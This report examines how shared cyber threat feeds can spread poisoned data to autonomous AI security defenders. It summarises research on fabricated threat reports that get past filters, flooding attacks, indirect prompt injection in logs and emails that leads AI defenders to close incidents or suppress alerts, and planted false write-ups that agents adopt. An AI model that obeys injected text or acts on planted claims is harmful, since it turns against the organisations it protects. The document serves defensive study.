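# Shared Threat Intelligence and the Spread of Poisoned Data Across AI Systems

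## Shared threat feeds and the AI systems that act on them

Cyber threat intelligence is information about attackers and their methods that organizations collect and share, so that an attack on one can help the others defend themselves. Much of it consists of indicators of compromise, which are pieces of data that signal an attack. An indicator may describe something on a computer, such as a malicious file or its hash, a short string computed from the file's contents that identifies it. It may also describe something on the network, such as an IP address, web address or domain name that the attacker's software contacts. A threat feed is a regularly updated stream of indicators or reports that many organizations receive. AI systems now use these feeds too, and some block traffic or close alerts without human approval. A false entry in a widely used feed could therefore mislead many AI systems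 at once.

Attackers reuse an attack against many targets, but each target sees only its own instance, so organizations share what they learn. Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues make this point in *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), a review of how organizations produce and share threat intelligence. In their example, an employee opens a PDF attached to an email. A script inside it fetches malware, which contacts the attacker's server, breaks into a database through a known flaw and sends out gigabytes of data. The company's logs mix the attacker's traces with internal machine names that mean nothing to outsiders, but the address of the attacker's server is useful to organizations the attacker has not yet reached. Analysts extract the address, describe the attack in a standard vocabulary, remove whatever identifies the victim and publish the result. A second organization validates the report and searches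 its own network for the same traces.

### From a suspicious file to an automatic block

Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, traced this route by sending their own indicators along it. They wrote harmless programs that looked suspicious because each contained a disabled imitation of a keylogger, software that records what a user types. Each time a program ran, it contacted a domain the researchers owned, using a name unique to that run, and left a modified copy of itself on the machine. The team submitted these programs to 30 security vendors and recorded every contact with the researchers' domains. Each name encoded the chain of runs that had led to it and a fingerprint of the machines involved. The program's own web requests carried a distinctive label, so the researchers could distinguish a run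 of the program from a lookup of the address by someone who had received it.

The researchers sent one of these programs to a threat intelligence platform, which ran it in a sandbox, an isolated machine for observing suspicious software. A second party, which had received nothing from the researchers, then obtained and ran the copy that the program had left behind. Another copy ended up back at the first platform and in a public collection. A blocklist provider listed the domain and the hash of one of the copies, and on about the eleventh day the domain's registrar suspended it, citing the blocklist. The domain then stopped working for everyone, including organizations that had never seen the file or heard of the list.

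Blocks usually come sooner than suspensions. Before a computer can contact a domain, a DNS service must translate the name into an address, and some of these services refuse to translate names they classify as malicious, without involving their customers in the decision. In the experiments, these blocks often came within 24 hours, and the fastest took about an hour.

The file was harmless but still passed through the whole chain. This does not prove that an attacker could get a legitimate company's domain blocked in the same way, because the programs imitated malware and the domains were new and had no honest users. It does show that a domain can be blocked with little confirmation. On average, only about one of the security companies whose verdicts VirusTotal collects had flagged the domain itself. Galloway and colleagues also found no meaningful correlation between the number of companies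 that flagged the web addresses and the blocking or suspension that followed.

### Formats and platforms

Sender and receiver need a common format to exchange indicators this way without retyping them. They usually use STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a language for describing indicators, malware, campaigns and the relations among them. A protocol called TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Indicator Information) carries these descriptions between computers. The US Department of Homeland Security contributed the first specifications of both, and members of the standards body OASIS approved the current version, 2.1, in June 2021 (OASIS, 2021). STIX now uses JSON, a text format of labeled fields that almost any program can read, and TAXII runs over ordinary web requests, as OASIS's *The Transition to STIX/TAXII 2* explains.

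STIX's designers expected machines to read its data. OASIS's *STIX 2.1 Interoperability Test Document Version 1.0* lists "threat mitigation system" among the product roles, alongside producers and platforms. It also covers sharing confidence, so a sender can state how sure it is of a claim, though the receiving system may not use that information.

Some threat intelligence is public or sold by subscription. Other intelligence stays within groups whose members trust one another, such as the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs). Many organizations exchange intelligence through dedicated software. Of the 18 practitioners Vasan and colleagues surveyed, 10 used sharing platforms such as MISP.

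### How an AI defender takes in shared material

An AI defender is a machine-learning model or AI agent that detects, investigates or blocks attacks on an organization. It typically works in a security operations center, the team and tools that monitor a company's systems. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) divides its work on alerts into four tasks: removing false alarms, ranking the remaining alerts, joining related alerts into one incident, and helping analysts with summaries and answers. The newer systems are agents built around a large language model. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes these agents as working in a loop, where they read the current state, choose an action such as a scan or a database query, and read the result before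 choosing again. Many agents also use retrieval, fetching outside documents for the language model to read before it answers or acts. The language model is commonly a base model, a general model such as GPT or Claude on which different companies build many products.

Shared intelligence can enter such a system as training data. For instance, *The Context Flywheel* (Plotnikov, Benhemo and colleagues, 2026) reports that public scores of how likely each software vulnerability is to be exploited now come from a model trained on evidence that several organizations pool. An error that enters this way becomes part of the model's parameters, so deleting the entry from the source has no effect on the model until someone retrains it.

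Retrieval changes the documents a model reads while leaving the model itself unchanged. According to Microsoft's documentation, its agent for sorting reported phishing emails automatically activates a plugin for the company's own threat intelligence, so otherwise unrelated customers have agents connected to a common source. A false document can mislead such an agent for as long as the document remains available to retrieve, and the agent may combine it with contradictory evidence from the customer's own network.

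Shared material also includes rules to enforce, such as blocklists. A system using a blocklist refuses any address on it without weighing evidence. Language models have begun to write such rules too. Plotnikov and colleagues cite work in which one model generates detection rules from threat intelligence and another evaluates them.

Their own system shows how much can depend on a single shared entry. It gives investigating agents a common model of how the parts of a company's computing environment relate, for example which deployment created which function. When an agent works out a relationship that the model lacks, the system proposes adding it for every organization. Organizations share only these general rules, never their own data. A wrong rule misleads every later investigation, whereas a correct rule that gets left out can come up again, so the designers have a human expert review each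 candidate before it is added. The expert accepted 42% of 656 candidates from 21 production environments. No attacker was involved, and the most common rejected candidate connected two things simply because they were in the same account.

### What AI systems do without a person's approval

AI systems have the most autonomy in sorting alerts. Microsoft describes its Security Alert Triage Agent, which separates real attacks from false positives, as autonomous. In 2026 it extended the agent from phishing to alerts about identities and cloud services. According to Microsoft, more than 90% of the emails that employees report in most organizations are harmless, and the agent closes those cases by itself. Another automated feature then uses its verdicts. A false negative at this stage removes a real attack from the alerts that analysts review.

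Some systems also stop attacks from spreading. Microsoft recommends full automatic remediation in its setup guide for Defender. Even the "Semi" setting lets the product's attack disruption cut a device off from the network or disable a user's account without manual approval. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the security company Blackpoint Cyber released an agent that contains high-confidence threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts on its own.

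It is unclear how many organizations let AI defenders act without human approval. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a vendor's survey of more than 1,500 security professionals, reports that 14% of respondents have AI that acts independently, including some remediation, 70% have AI that acts only with human approval, and 13% have AI that only recommends actions. Among chief security officers, 18% reported independent action, compared with 9% of threat analysts. A survey by another vendor, Kai, found that 32% of organizations allow automated remediation without human approval, according to Campus Technology's *AI Attacks Push Organizations Toward Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2026). Kai's survey dealt largely with fixing known vulnerabilities, and its question covered any kind of automation, so Darktrace's 14% is probably the better estimate for AI defenders. That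 figure may still be too low. Darktrace suspects that some respondents cannot tell which kinds of AI they are running, and someone who believes a human approves every action may have a product with automatic containment switched on.

In the survey by Vasan and colleagues, 15 of the 18 practitioners said they use scripted parsing to turn attack logs into shareable intelligence, 13 said they use manual analysis, and only 3 said they use language models. People are thus still involved at one of the points where data enters the shared pool, at least in the five organizations that took part. In the experiments of Galloway and colleagues, however, vendors' sandboxes extracted indicators within seconds of running a file.

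There is little field evidence on how well AI defenders do this work. Ndichu and colleagues found that few of the 87 core studies they reviewed tested a system in production. Nie and colleagues reviewed 100 papers on security agents and concluded that researchers have built agents that can act, but not yet agents with bounded authority or auditable behavior.

### The argument for a common danger

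Researchers were worried about poisoned threat intelligence before today's language models existed. By 2018, some had built programs that mined social media and vulnerability databases for news of software flaws, for use by AI defenders. Khurana, Mittal and Joshi (2018) warned in *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems* that attackers could poison these open sources. Poisoning means deliberately placing false or harmful content in data that a system learns from or consults. An attacker might invent a flaw in the Firefox browser so that defenders waste effort on it or change their policies. Another might describe a real flaw in the MySQL database as the wrong type, or deny that it exists, which would lower an AI defender's confidence in a true report.

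As a remedy, they built a filter that scored the credibility of Reddit posts using their text and features such as the age and standing of the author's account. It was about 72% accurate on a balanced test set, and it accepted about a quarter of the posts that human annotators had judged not credible. These were ordinary doubtful posts, whereas an attacker who knew about the filter could cultivate an old, well-regarded account, so the accuracy figure probably overstates how well the filter would work against a deliberate attack.

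Khurana and colleagues were thinking of the harm to an organization that believes a false post. The present worry concerns many organizations at once, and it takes five steps:

1. Many defenders draw on the same source.
2. An attacker can get something false into it.
3. Defenders act on it without an independent check that would expose it.
4. So they fail together and cannot correct one another.
5. Failing together does more harm than the same number of separate failures.

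The fourth step follows from the first three and depends mostly on the word "independent" in the third. Looking up a suspicious domain in a second feed is not an independent check if that feed copied the entry from the first. Galloway and colleagues warn that vendors often reshare one another's labels, which can create an illusion of consensus. Human approval has the same weakness, since the analyst who approves a block may be relying on the same entry that led the system to propose it. A defender does have an independent check if it compares the claim with its own traffic and finds that a supposedly malicious server has delivered its payroll software for years. Defenders with such evidence could expose the error for everyone else, in which case the fourth step fails too.

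The fifth step needs separate support, because it doesn't follow from anything about feeds or AI. Suppose ten hospitals in one region block the same laboratory's server by mistake. If they do so on ten different days, each can send its urgent samples through a neighbor, but if they all do so on the same morning, none of them can. However, hospitals that lose the service together will also notice sooner that something is wrong with the list, and one correction at the source can restore service to all of them. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly the correction comes and what the hospitals can do in the meantime.

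Even if all five steps hold, defenders still have reason to share threat data, because a defender who does not share faces every attack without warnings from others. The same chain that got a harmless program's domain blocked within a day also carries real attackers' domains, which protects organizations that those attackers have not yet reached. An organization that gave up its feeds would avoid their false entries, but it would learn the address of the server in Vasan and colleagues' example only after one of its own employees had opened the PDF.

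## How far defenders depend on the same sources

The first step of the argument is that many defenders draw on the same source. Two organizations may have the same entries on their lists, or they may receive mostly different entries through the same intermediary. In the second case, their lists look unrelated, but a false entry at the intermediary can still reach both. Researchers have found little overlap in the contents of feeds, but heavy reliance on a few companies that pass material along.

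### How the researchers traced the files

The best evidence about these routes comes from the experiment by Galloway and colleagues. They sent harmless programs to 30 vendors: antivirus companies, sandbox services and threat intelligence platforms such as VirusTotal, which collect material from many contributors and redistribute it. Each vendor received its own version of the file, so if someone else later ran that version or looked up its domain, the researchers knew which vendor had received it first.

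Each run contacted a domain name that also listed the earlier runs, each with a random code and a fingerprint of the machine. The file computed the fingerprint from the machine's memory, manufacturer and operating system installation date. If a platform runs the original, an unknown company runs the copy, and the platform then runs the copy of that copy, the last domain name lists all three runs in order, which shows that the file left the platform and came back. The researchers observed such loops. They had the files stop copying themselves after five generations to keep the experiment from growing without limit.

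A fingerprint can show that two runs used similar machines, but not who owned them. Twelve vendors published analysis reports that included the domain name with its unique code, which linked about a quarter of the runs to their owners. Two doctoral students identified more runs from details of the machines and networks, bringing the total to 55%. For the rest, an algorithm grouped runs that matched on at least three of five features. Of the resulting 62 groups, 19 were vendors the researchers could identify and 43 were outsiders to whom they had sent nothing. When they tested the algorithm on runs whose owners they knew, it sometimes split one vendor into two but never merged two vendors, so the true number of parties is probably somewhat below 62.

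### A few companies relay most of the material

After 20 of the 30 submissions (67%), someone ran the file, almost always within half an hour. Only five vendors (17%) shared what they had extracted, and only two contributed to the suspension of a domain. Sandbox services publish their reports for anyone to read, but only one of the six in the map of sharing relationships sent files to many others.

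Galloway and colleagues use the term "nexus vendor" for a company that both receives files from others and passes files on. They identified four. They saw no files from other vendors arrive at one of these, but included it because it runs a public feed built from outside contributions. Sharing was concentrated among a few senders. Of the 103 links from senders to recipients, 99 came from the five most active senders, and 37 came from a single platform.

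In their conference presentation, Galloway and colleagues reported that five of nine antivirus companies took material from the platforms, while only one shared its own. An organization can therefore depend on a platform it has never dealt with if the maker of its antivirus software takes material from that platform.

Domains were shared more widely than files. Several vendors that never passed on a file did pass on the domain it had contacted, usually to a nexus vendor. In extreme cases, the researchers recorded more than 100 lookups of a domain per day during the first week, over 20 times the number of runs of the file. Many recipients of a domain therefore probably never had the file and could not run it to check the accusation. According to Galloway and colleagues, recipients of a feed are also often forbidden to investigate in ways that would send traffic to the listed addresses. This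 matters for the argument's third step because a defender in that position has to find independent evidence elsewhere, for instance in its own traffic logs.

Files were shared at very different speeds. One nexus platform passed them on after about an hour. An antivirus company waited about two days, and a burst of new runs followed once it had shared them. About half of all runs took place more than three days after submission, and new parties kept appearing for up to four weeks. The sharing delays lengthened the time until a block or suspension by up to 20%. Such a delay leaves organizations unprotected against a real attack, but it also gives someone time to withdraw a false entry.

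In one example from the presentation, a file uploaded to a platform reached a nexus vendor within about ten minutes. Within six hours, it had also reached parties on Russian and Chinese networks and others who hid their location. The researchers could not identify most of these recipients.

### Why the blocks were not a test of poisoning

The researchers ran the experiment three times, each time with different files and three new domains. Blocklists, DNS services or the registrar acted against all nine domains, and the registrar suspended six. A vendor that blocked the domain of an apparent keylogger was responding reasonably to the evidence it had, so these results should not be counted as nine successful poisonings.

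The third round came closer to a false accusation. It used WinRAR, a popular file-compression program, inside an encrypted wrapper. Between 31 and 40 of the 72 antivirus engines on VirusTotal flagged the file, at least as many as had flagged the imitation keylogger, and the registrar suspended all three domains. The engines had apparently reacted to the wrapper, since its contents were harmless. Even so, a real test of poisoning would use an established domain, because vendors could weigh its long record of ordinary traffic against the new evidence.

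The map is also incomplete because it covers only free public services. Premium services usually run their customers' files in private, so they may share less with one another. The map also shows links among vendors rather than among the organizations they protect. Estimating how many hospitals or banks a false entry at one nexus vendor would reach would also require knowing which products those hospitals and banks use and what the products do with the entry.

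### When vendors repeat one another

Many people judge a suspicious file by the number of companies that flag it. On VirusTotal, an average of 27.5 companies flagged each of the researchers' files, but these detections may not be independent, because some companies may have copied their labels from others on the list. Galloway and colleagues warn of this illusion of consensus and advise researchers to allow for it when deciding how many detections count as proof. How much to discount the number depends on how strongly the companies' errors are correlated.

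The warning comes from earlier work on antivirus labels by Wang and colleagues (2023), which Galloway and colleagues cite. Galloway and colleagues did not measure the copying of labels in their own experiment, but they mapped the routes along which it could happen and could distinguish a vendor that ran the file from one that only looked up the domain. The difference matters because a vendor that runs a file makes a new observation, even if it is of the same evidence, while a vendor that repeats a label adds no new information.

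Their figures suggest copying is far from universal, at least for domains. An average of 27.5 companies flagged a file, but only about three flagged the web address it contacted, and fewer still flagged the domain. If most companies copied every flag they came across, far more would have flagged the address and the domain. False consensus is therefore probably a greater danger with files than with new domains.

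### Feeds with almost nothing in common

Studies of what feeds contain seem to point the other way. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared the indicators of two leading commercial vendors with each other and with four large open feeds, and found almost no overlap. To check whether the vendors were simply watching different attackers, the study also looked at 22 attacker groups that both vendors claimed to track, and found an average overlap of only 2.5% to 4.0%. *Commercial threat intelligence*, a summary of the research for general readers, puts the overlap across all the data at 13% at most.

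The few indicators that appeared in both commercial feeds appeared in the second a month after the first, on average. If false entries spread at the same speed, they would usually have been public for weeks before reaching the second feed, and someone might have noticed the mistake by then.

*Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) found more overlap than the 2020 study, but measured it differently. It examined the blocklist of the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a large community that shared threat data during the pandemic. Existing abuse detection systems already covered 58.4% of the blocklist's domains when the community listed them, but only 25.1% of the domains related to COVID-19. These percentages compare one list with many systems combined, whereas the 2020 study compared feeds with each other, so they do not show that feeds became more alike between the two studies.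 A feed can share few entries with any single other feed even if most of its entries appear somewhere else.

Feeds can overlap little and still depend on a few relays. If ten feeds of 10,000 entries each take the same 300 entries from one relay, and each collects the other 9,700 by itself, any two feeds overlap by 3%. That is within the range that Bouwman and colleagues found for the 22 groups, yet a false entry among the 300 reaches all ten feeds. The overlap would also be 3% if each pair of feeds shared a different 300 entries, but then no false entry would reach more than two feeds. Because the average overlap is the same in both cases, telling them apart requires knowing how many feeds contain the most widely shared entries, and whether an attacker can get a false entry in among them.

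The tracing experiment shows how two lists of indicators can overlap very little even when data passes from one to the other. Vendors share only some of what they find, and in the experiment each vendor left more than half of the indicators it produced unshared. One antivirus company ran the files 213 times, and each run produced a new domain name. Only 16 of those names turned up at one nexus platform and 12 at another. Someone comparing the company's list with either platform's would have found an overlap of less than 8% and might have concluded that the two were largely unrelated. The experiment exaggerates the effect, because real malware usually contacts the same domain from many machines rather than a new one on each run.

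Vendors also have a commercial reason to hold entries back. Galloway and colleagues point out that a delay can make a feed exclusive for a while, citing *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019), a comparison of public and commercial feeds. Low overlap may therefore partly reflect what vendors choose to sell and when, rather than what they know.

The two bodies of evidence also cover different parts of the market. Galloway and colleagues traced files through free services, while Bouwman and colleagues compared two expensive ones. Free services may depend heavily on a few relays while premium feeds are much more independent, but this would protect few organizations if they use both kinds. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals who pay for threat intelligence, and most of them combined it with free sources, so customers of two unrelated commercial vendors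 may still share a free feed. The interviewees also tended to choose sources that saved their analysts time, and poor coverage bothered them less than the researchers had expected. The sample is small, but nothing in the answers suggests that customers choose their feeds to be independent of one another.

Low overlap is also a disadvantage for defenders, because a second feed does little to help them catch false entries in the first. Suppose the second feed contains 4% of the genuine entries in the first and none of the false ones. An analyst is 90% sure that an entry is genuine, but does not find it in the second feed. Since 96% of genuine entries are missing there too, the analyst should still be 89.6% sure. Finding the entry in the second feed would be strong evidence in this example that it is genuine, but much weaker evidence if that feed sometimes copies from the first.

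### A public program with one dominant contributor

Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) is the US government's free service for exchanging indicators between computers. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, created it in 2016. Its participants include federal agencies, companies, foreign partners and some of the industry sharing centers, which have members of their own. If many organizations acted automatically on this one official feed, that would be the simplest case in which the first step of the argument holds.

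Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) has become too small to be a common source for defenders. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) that the number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 105 in 2024, of which 18 were federal. But the number of indicators shared rose from about 1 million to more than 10 million from 2023 to 2024. Most of the increase came from one private cybersecurity platform that joined in March 2024. It supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal collection.

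The platform passes on data that its customers contribute, so the entries originate with many organizations but go through one company. If that company's checks failed, most of what AIS distributes could be affected. The inspector general was more worried that the company might leave. AIS had already lost a large contributor in 2022, when a federal participant that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped sharing and the yearly total fell from 9.9 million to 0.8 million. A feed with a hundred recipients can depend almost entirely on one contributor, and the recipients would not notice this from the number of entries they receive.

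CISA intends to make AIS part of a larger platform. It announced in *Enabling Threat-Informed Cybersecurity* that it would consolidate its threat intelligence services under the name Threat Intelligence Enterprise Services. GovConWire reported that CISA planned a contract for the platform, worth $50 million to $100 million and running until April 2029. According to DHS OIG, the platform is also supposed to connect to commercial feeds and other intelligence platforms. This would give participants more sources to compare, but it would also create another route for data to pass between feeds that are now largely separate.

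The legal basis for this sharing is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from certain kinds of liability when they share threat data with one another and with the government. The Act expired on September 30, 2025. Congress revived it on November 12 and extended it through January 30, 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* By late November 2026 the Act had lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). It was due to expire again on September 30, 2026, but a temporary funding bill moved the date to December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). As of early December 2026 the Act is in force, but it will expire within days unless Congress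 extends it.

Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the cyber threat-sharing law through 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). A long-term renewal has stalled in the Senate, where Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the law, insists on adding a provision about speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

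AIS could continue even if the Act expires. CISA told the inspector general in 2025 that it had no near-term plans to discontinue the service, which costs about $1 million a month. But its officials expected companies to share fewer indicators without the Act. If the more cautious companies stopped contributing, AIS would depend even more on the few that remained.

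## What poisoning a feed means, and when an AI system believes it

A false entry at one of the main relays could mislead many organizations, but only if an attacker can insert it (the second step of the argument) and defenders act on it without an independent check (the third). Experiments suggest that inserting a false entry is easy where a source draws on text that anyone can publish. Whether defenders act on the entry unchecked varies by claim and depends mostly on what the AI system can compare the claim with.

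### Poisoning, error, evasion and flooding

Poisoning is the deliberate planting of false or harmful content. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) distinguishes static poisoning, which happens before a system goes into use, from live poisoning of the feedback and outside material that a running system takes in. A false entry in a threat feed is live poisoning when an AI defender looks it up. If someone later trains a model on the feed, the same entry can also corrupt the training data.

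An honest error is false content that nobody planted. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, leaves out flaws such as ordinary inaccuracy. An attacker can choose the address whose loss hurts an organization most and when to list it, whereas a typing error lists a random address, and most addresses matter little to any one organization. Once an organization has blocked the wrong server, though, it may make little difference whether someone planted the entry.

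An incident involving Tor shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. Tor is a network of volunteer-run computers, called relays, that hides where its users' traffic comes from. *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024), a post on the project's blog, describes how someone sent traffic with forged return addresses in October 2024, making Tor relays appear to be scanning other people's networks for weaknesses. Automated systems then sent abuse complaints to the data centers that hosted the relays. Some hosting companies suspended or blocked relays, and a few relays went offline for a time, though Tor's users noticed nothing.

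This case counts as poisoning because an attacker staged the evidence, apparently to get the relays onto blocklists, even though the organizations that complained had no wish to deceive anyone. The attacker needed no access to the blocklists and only had to mislead those who report to them. A hosting company could have checked the complaints independently, because its own records of outgoing traffic should have shown no scans. According to gus, some of the parties involved refused to investigate, which made the attack more effective.

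Evasion means disguising an attack so that a detector does not recognize it, for example by altering a malicious file so that its hash no longer matches the one on a list. The list itself is unchanged. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes a case that is both evasion and poisoning. An attacker leaves text in a log entry, an email header or a web page that an AI assistant will read when it investigates the break-in, to make the assistant close a serious incident or pass it to a human too late. The text disguises the attack and also puts harmful content in data that the assistant consults. At first it misleads only the organization under attack, but it becomes a problem for others if the assistant's verdict goes out as shared intelligence.

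Flooding means burying true reports under false ones. It works by volume, so no single item has to be convincing. Accurate reports can also flood a feed. If an attacker sends a thousand rewordings of one accurate report, together they hide everything else that arrived that day. This is hardly poisoning, because a defender who read all thousand would not form a false belief about the threat.

### What an attacker might want

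In the Tor case, the attacker apparently wanted defenders to block something harmless. Another attacker might want to hide a real attack. *AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives a constructed example in which an attacker, before using a new domain to spread malware, publishes a blog post where an invented security company says it investigated the domain and found it harmless. The researchers added the post to about 300 excerpts modeled on threat reports and news, then asked a language model about the domain. Relying on that one post, the model answered that the domain was benign. When the researchers also gave it a credibility score for each source, it answered that it did not know.

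This is a single constructed example, and the collection contained no genuine document about the domain. But a collection normally has no genuine document about a new domain on the day an attacker starts using it.

Some false reports only waste defenders' effort. The fake Firefox flaw that Khurana and colleagues imagined would do this, and so do false claims of data breaches. *False Alarms, Real Damage* (Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira, 2025) describes scammers who offer stolen data that turns out to be fabricated or years old. News media and threat feeds sometimes repeat these claims before anyone verifies them. In January 2024, for instance, Europcar had to deny that someone had stolen data on 50 million of its users. Such scammers mostly want to sell the data, so they may not care whether defenders hear of it. In that case, they are trying to defraud buyers, and the claim reaches the feed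 because someone else repeated it in good faith.

An attacker can also write instructions into the data for the AI system that reads it. This is called indirect prompt injection, and Vassilev and colleagues list it separately from data poisoning. It works when the system mistakes text it should analyze for a request it should carry out, and it doesn't require the system to believe a false claim. AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* (2026) reports that material an AI agent examines for security problems can make the agent act against its own user.

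*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) measured how often such instructions work on AI defenders. Barnes put four language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek 3.2) in charge of 40 simulated security incidents each and planted instructions in the logs and emails they had to read. Obvious attempts to override a model's orders succeeded at most 7% of the time. Instructions phrased to fit the context of the investigation succeeded 15% to 25% of the time. Instructions with several steps or in several languages succeeded at most 10% of the time.

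Some texts are hard to classify as either misinformation or instructions. The blog post in Jia and colleagues' example also advised readers to suppress alerts about the domain. A human analyst would treat this as advice to weigh, but an AI agent that controls the alerts might simply follow it.

### Getting false reports past a filter

Shafee and colleagues tested what happens when false reports enter a system that turns public text into warnings. They based its design on earlier systems and divided it into five stages. The system collects text from social media, blogs and reports. A machine-learning model picks out the texts about security. Analysts check these on a dashboard, the system ranks the threats by severity, and the organization acts on them. Texts that the analysts confirm also go back into the model's training data.

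Designers could restrict such a system to trusted sources, but it would then miss early warnings. A study that Shafee and colleagues cite found that tweets about a flaw appeared up to 148 days before the US vulnerability database listed it.

For the first attack, they took 11,074 genuine security tweets and had ChatGPT-4o rewrite them so that they still looked like threat reports but no longer described any threat. They then asked several models whether the texts concerned security. A neural network built for this task wrongly accepted 97% of them. ChatGPT-4o, which had written the fakes, accepted 75%, and GPT-5-mini accepted 68%. Fakes based on longer threat reports gave similar results.

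These rates are high partly because the researchers refined their instructions to ChatGPT until the neural network accepted more than 80% of the fakes. Three analysts also removed 1,340 fakes that did not look enough like security news. With the first version of the instructions, the neural network accepted 87% of the fakes and ChatGPT-4o accepted 51%. The higher rates therefore apply to an attacker who can practice on the filter or a similar one.

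Shafee and colleagues call this attack evasion because the fakes get past a classifier, and they use "poisoning" only for corrupting training data. Under the broader definition used here, the attacker has already poisoned the source by placing the fakes where the system collects its text.

The models had to judge whether a text was about security, not whether it was true. A typical fake was something like a software upgrade notice that resembled a warning. It could waste an analyst's time, but it didn't claim that any server was malicious. A false claim about the security of a real product would not have to be disguised, because it is already about security.

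In the same experiment, the researchers also made 23,547 texts by swapping the names of products, organizations and vulnerabilities in genuine tweets, which can turn a true warning into a false one. The neural network accepted 82% of these texts, and the researchers counted each acceptance as correct because the texts concerned security. A relevance filter therefore gives little protection against false reports.

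For the flooding attack, the researchers used these altered tweets and also had another language model write ten paraphrases of each genuine tweet, 110,740 in all. The neural network accepted 88% of the paraphrases. Suppose a team can read 200 reports a day and usually receives 100, all genuine. An attacker sends 900 paraphrases of old reports, and the filter lets through 88%, or 792. If the team reads 200 of the 892 reports at random, it will see about 22 of the 100 genuine ones. Removing exact duplicates would not help, because each paraphrase is worded differently.

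In the last attack, the researchers added 9,402 fakes to the neural network's training data in seven rounds, labeled as genuine security news. They measured the damage by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of accepted texts that are genuine) and recall (the share of genuine texts that the network accepts):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score was 0.93 after the first 500 fakes and still 0.90 after 4,500, but it had fallen to 0.57 after all 9,402. Precision was then 0.69 and recall was 0.49, meaning the network missed about half of the genuine security tweets, compared with 7% after the first round. By that point nearly half of the texts labeled as security news were fakes, so an attacker would need to persist as well as write good fakes.

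A fake can do damage at the later stages only if the model first accepts it. It then reaches the dashboard, where it competes with genuine reports for the analysts' attention. If an analyst confirms it, it enters the training data and can make the model worse at recognizing real threats.

However, the experiment did not properly test the analysts' part in this chain. Their stand-ins were the same three analysts who had picked out the convincing fakes. They knew that every text was fake and judged only whether it resembled security news. It is unknown how many fakes a working analyst would confirm, although Jia and colleagues cite a study by Huang and colleagues which concluded that people cannot tell generated threat intelligence from genuine, whatever their background.

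There is also little field evidence for the second step. Shafee and colleagues note that confirmed cases of attackers poisoning a threat intelligence platform rarely become public. The remaining evidence comes from experiments, false breach claims and incidents like the one at Tor, which together show two ways to poison a source. An attacker can write fake text for a source that collects public text, using one chatbot query per fake, or stage traffic for a source that relies on sensors to record it.

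### One false write-up among thousands

An AI system may not act on a false report that gets past a filter. Park, Choi and Nam (2026), in *Poisoned Playbooks*, tested whether an AI agent changes its plans after reading one false document. Their agents looked for ways to exploit vulnerabilities, as companies do to find holes in their own systems before attackers do. The tasks included 11 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in breaking into a deliberately flawed program, and 11 real vulnerabilities in products such as SharePoint and OpenSSL.

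The agent could search a library of 8,651 security write-ups, in which people explain how they solved such problems. For each task, the researchers spent 30 to 60 minutes writing one false write-up. It looked like an ordinary write-up but centered on a false technical claim, such as that a component contained a safeguard that made the flaw harmless. The researchers counted a claim as adopted if the agent's strategy depended on something found only in the false write-up. Some agents dismissed a real flaw, some went after one that did not exist, and some found the right flaw but used a method that could not work.

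In some tests, the researchers gave the false write-up directly to the agent along with the program's files, so that they could study belief separately from search. In others, they put it in a copy of the library and let the agent search for itself and use its tools. The agent usually found the write-up. It appeared at or near the top of the results in the successful attacks, and when an attack failed, the agent had often read the write-up and rejected it.

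| Tasks | Model | What could contradict the false claim | Claims adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges | Claude | Correct write-ups withheld | 5 of 5 |
| Challenges | GPT-5.3 | Correct write-ups withheld | 9 of 9 |
| Challenges | Gemini 3.0 Pro | Correct write-ups withheld | 9 of 9 |
| Well-known real vulnerabilities | Claude Opus 4.6 | The model's own knowledge | 0 of 3 |
| Real vulnerabilities published after the model's training | Claude Opus 4.6 | Almost nothing | 7 of 7 |
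| A Redis vulnerability published after the model's training | Claude Opus 4.6 | The model's knowledge of how Redis isolates scripts | 0 of 1 |

The perfect scores for the challenges do not mean that agents believe every false document they find, because the researchers had withheld the correct write-ups, giving the false one what they call an information monopoly. Most of the challenges also come from a Korean training site, and little exists about them in English. All three companies have since released newer models, which may have enough knowledge to reject some of the same claims.

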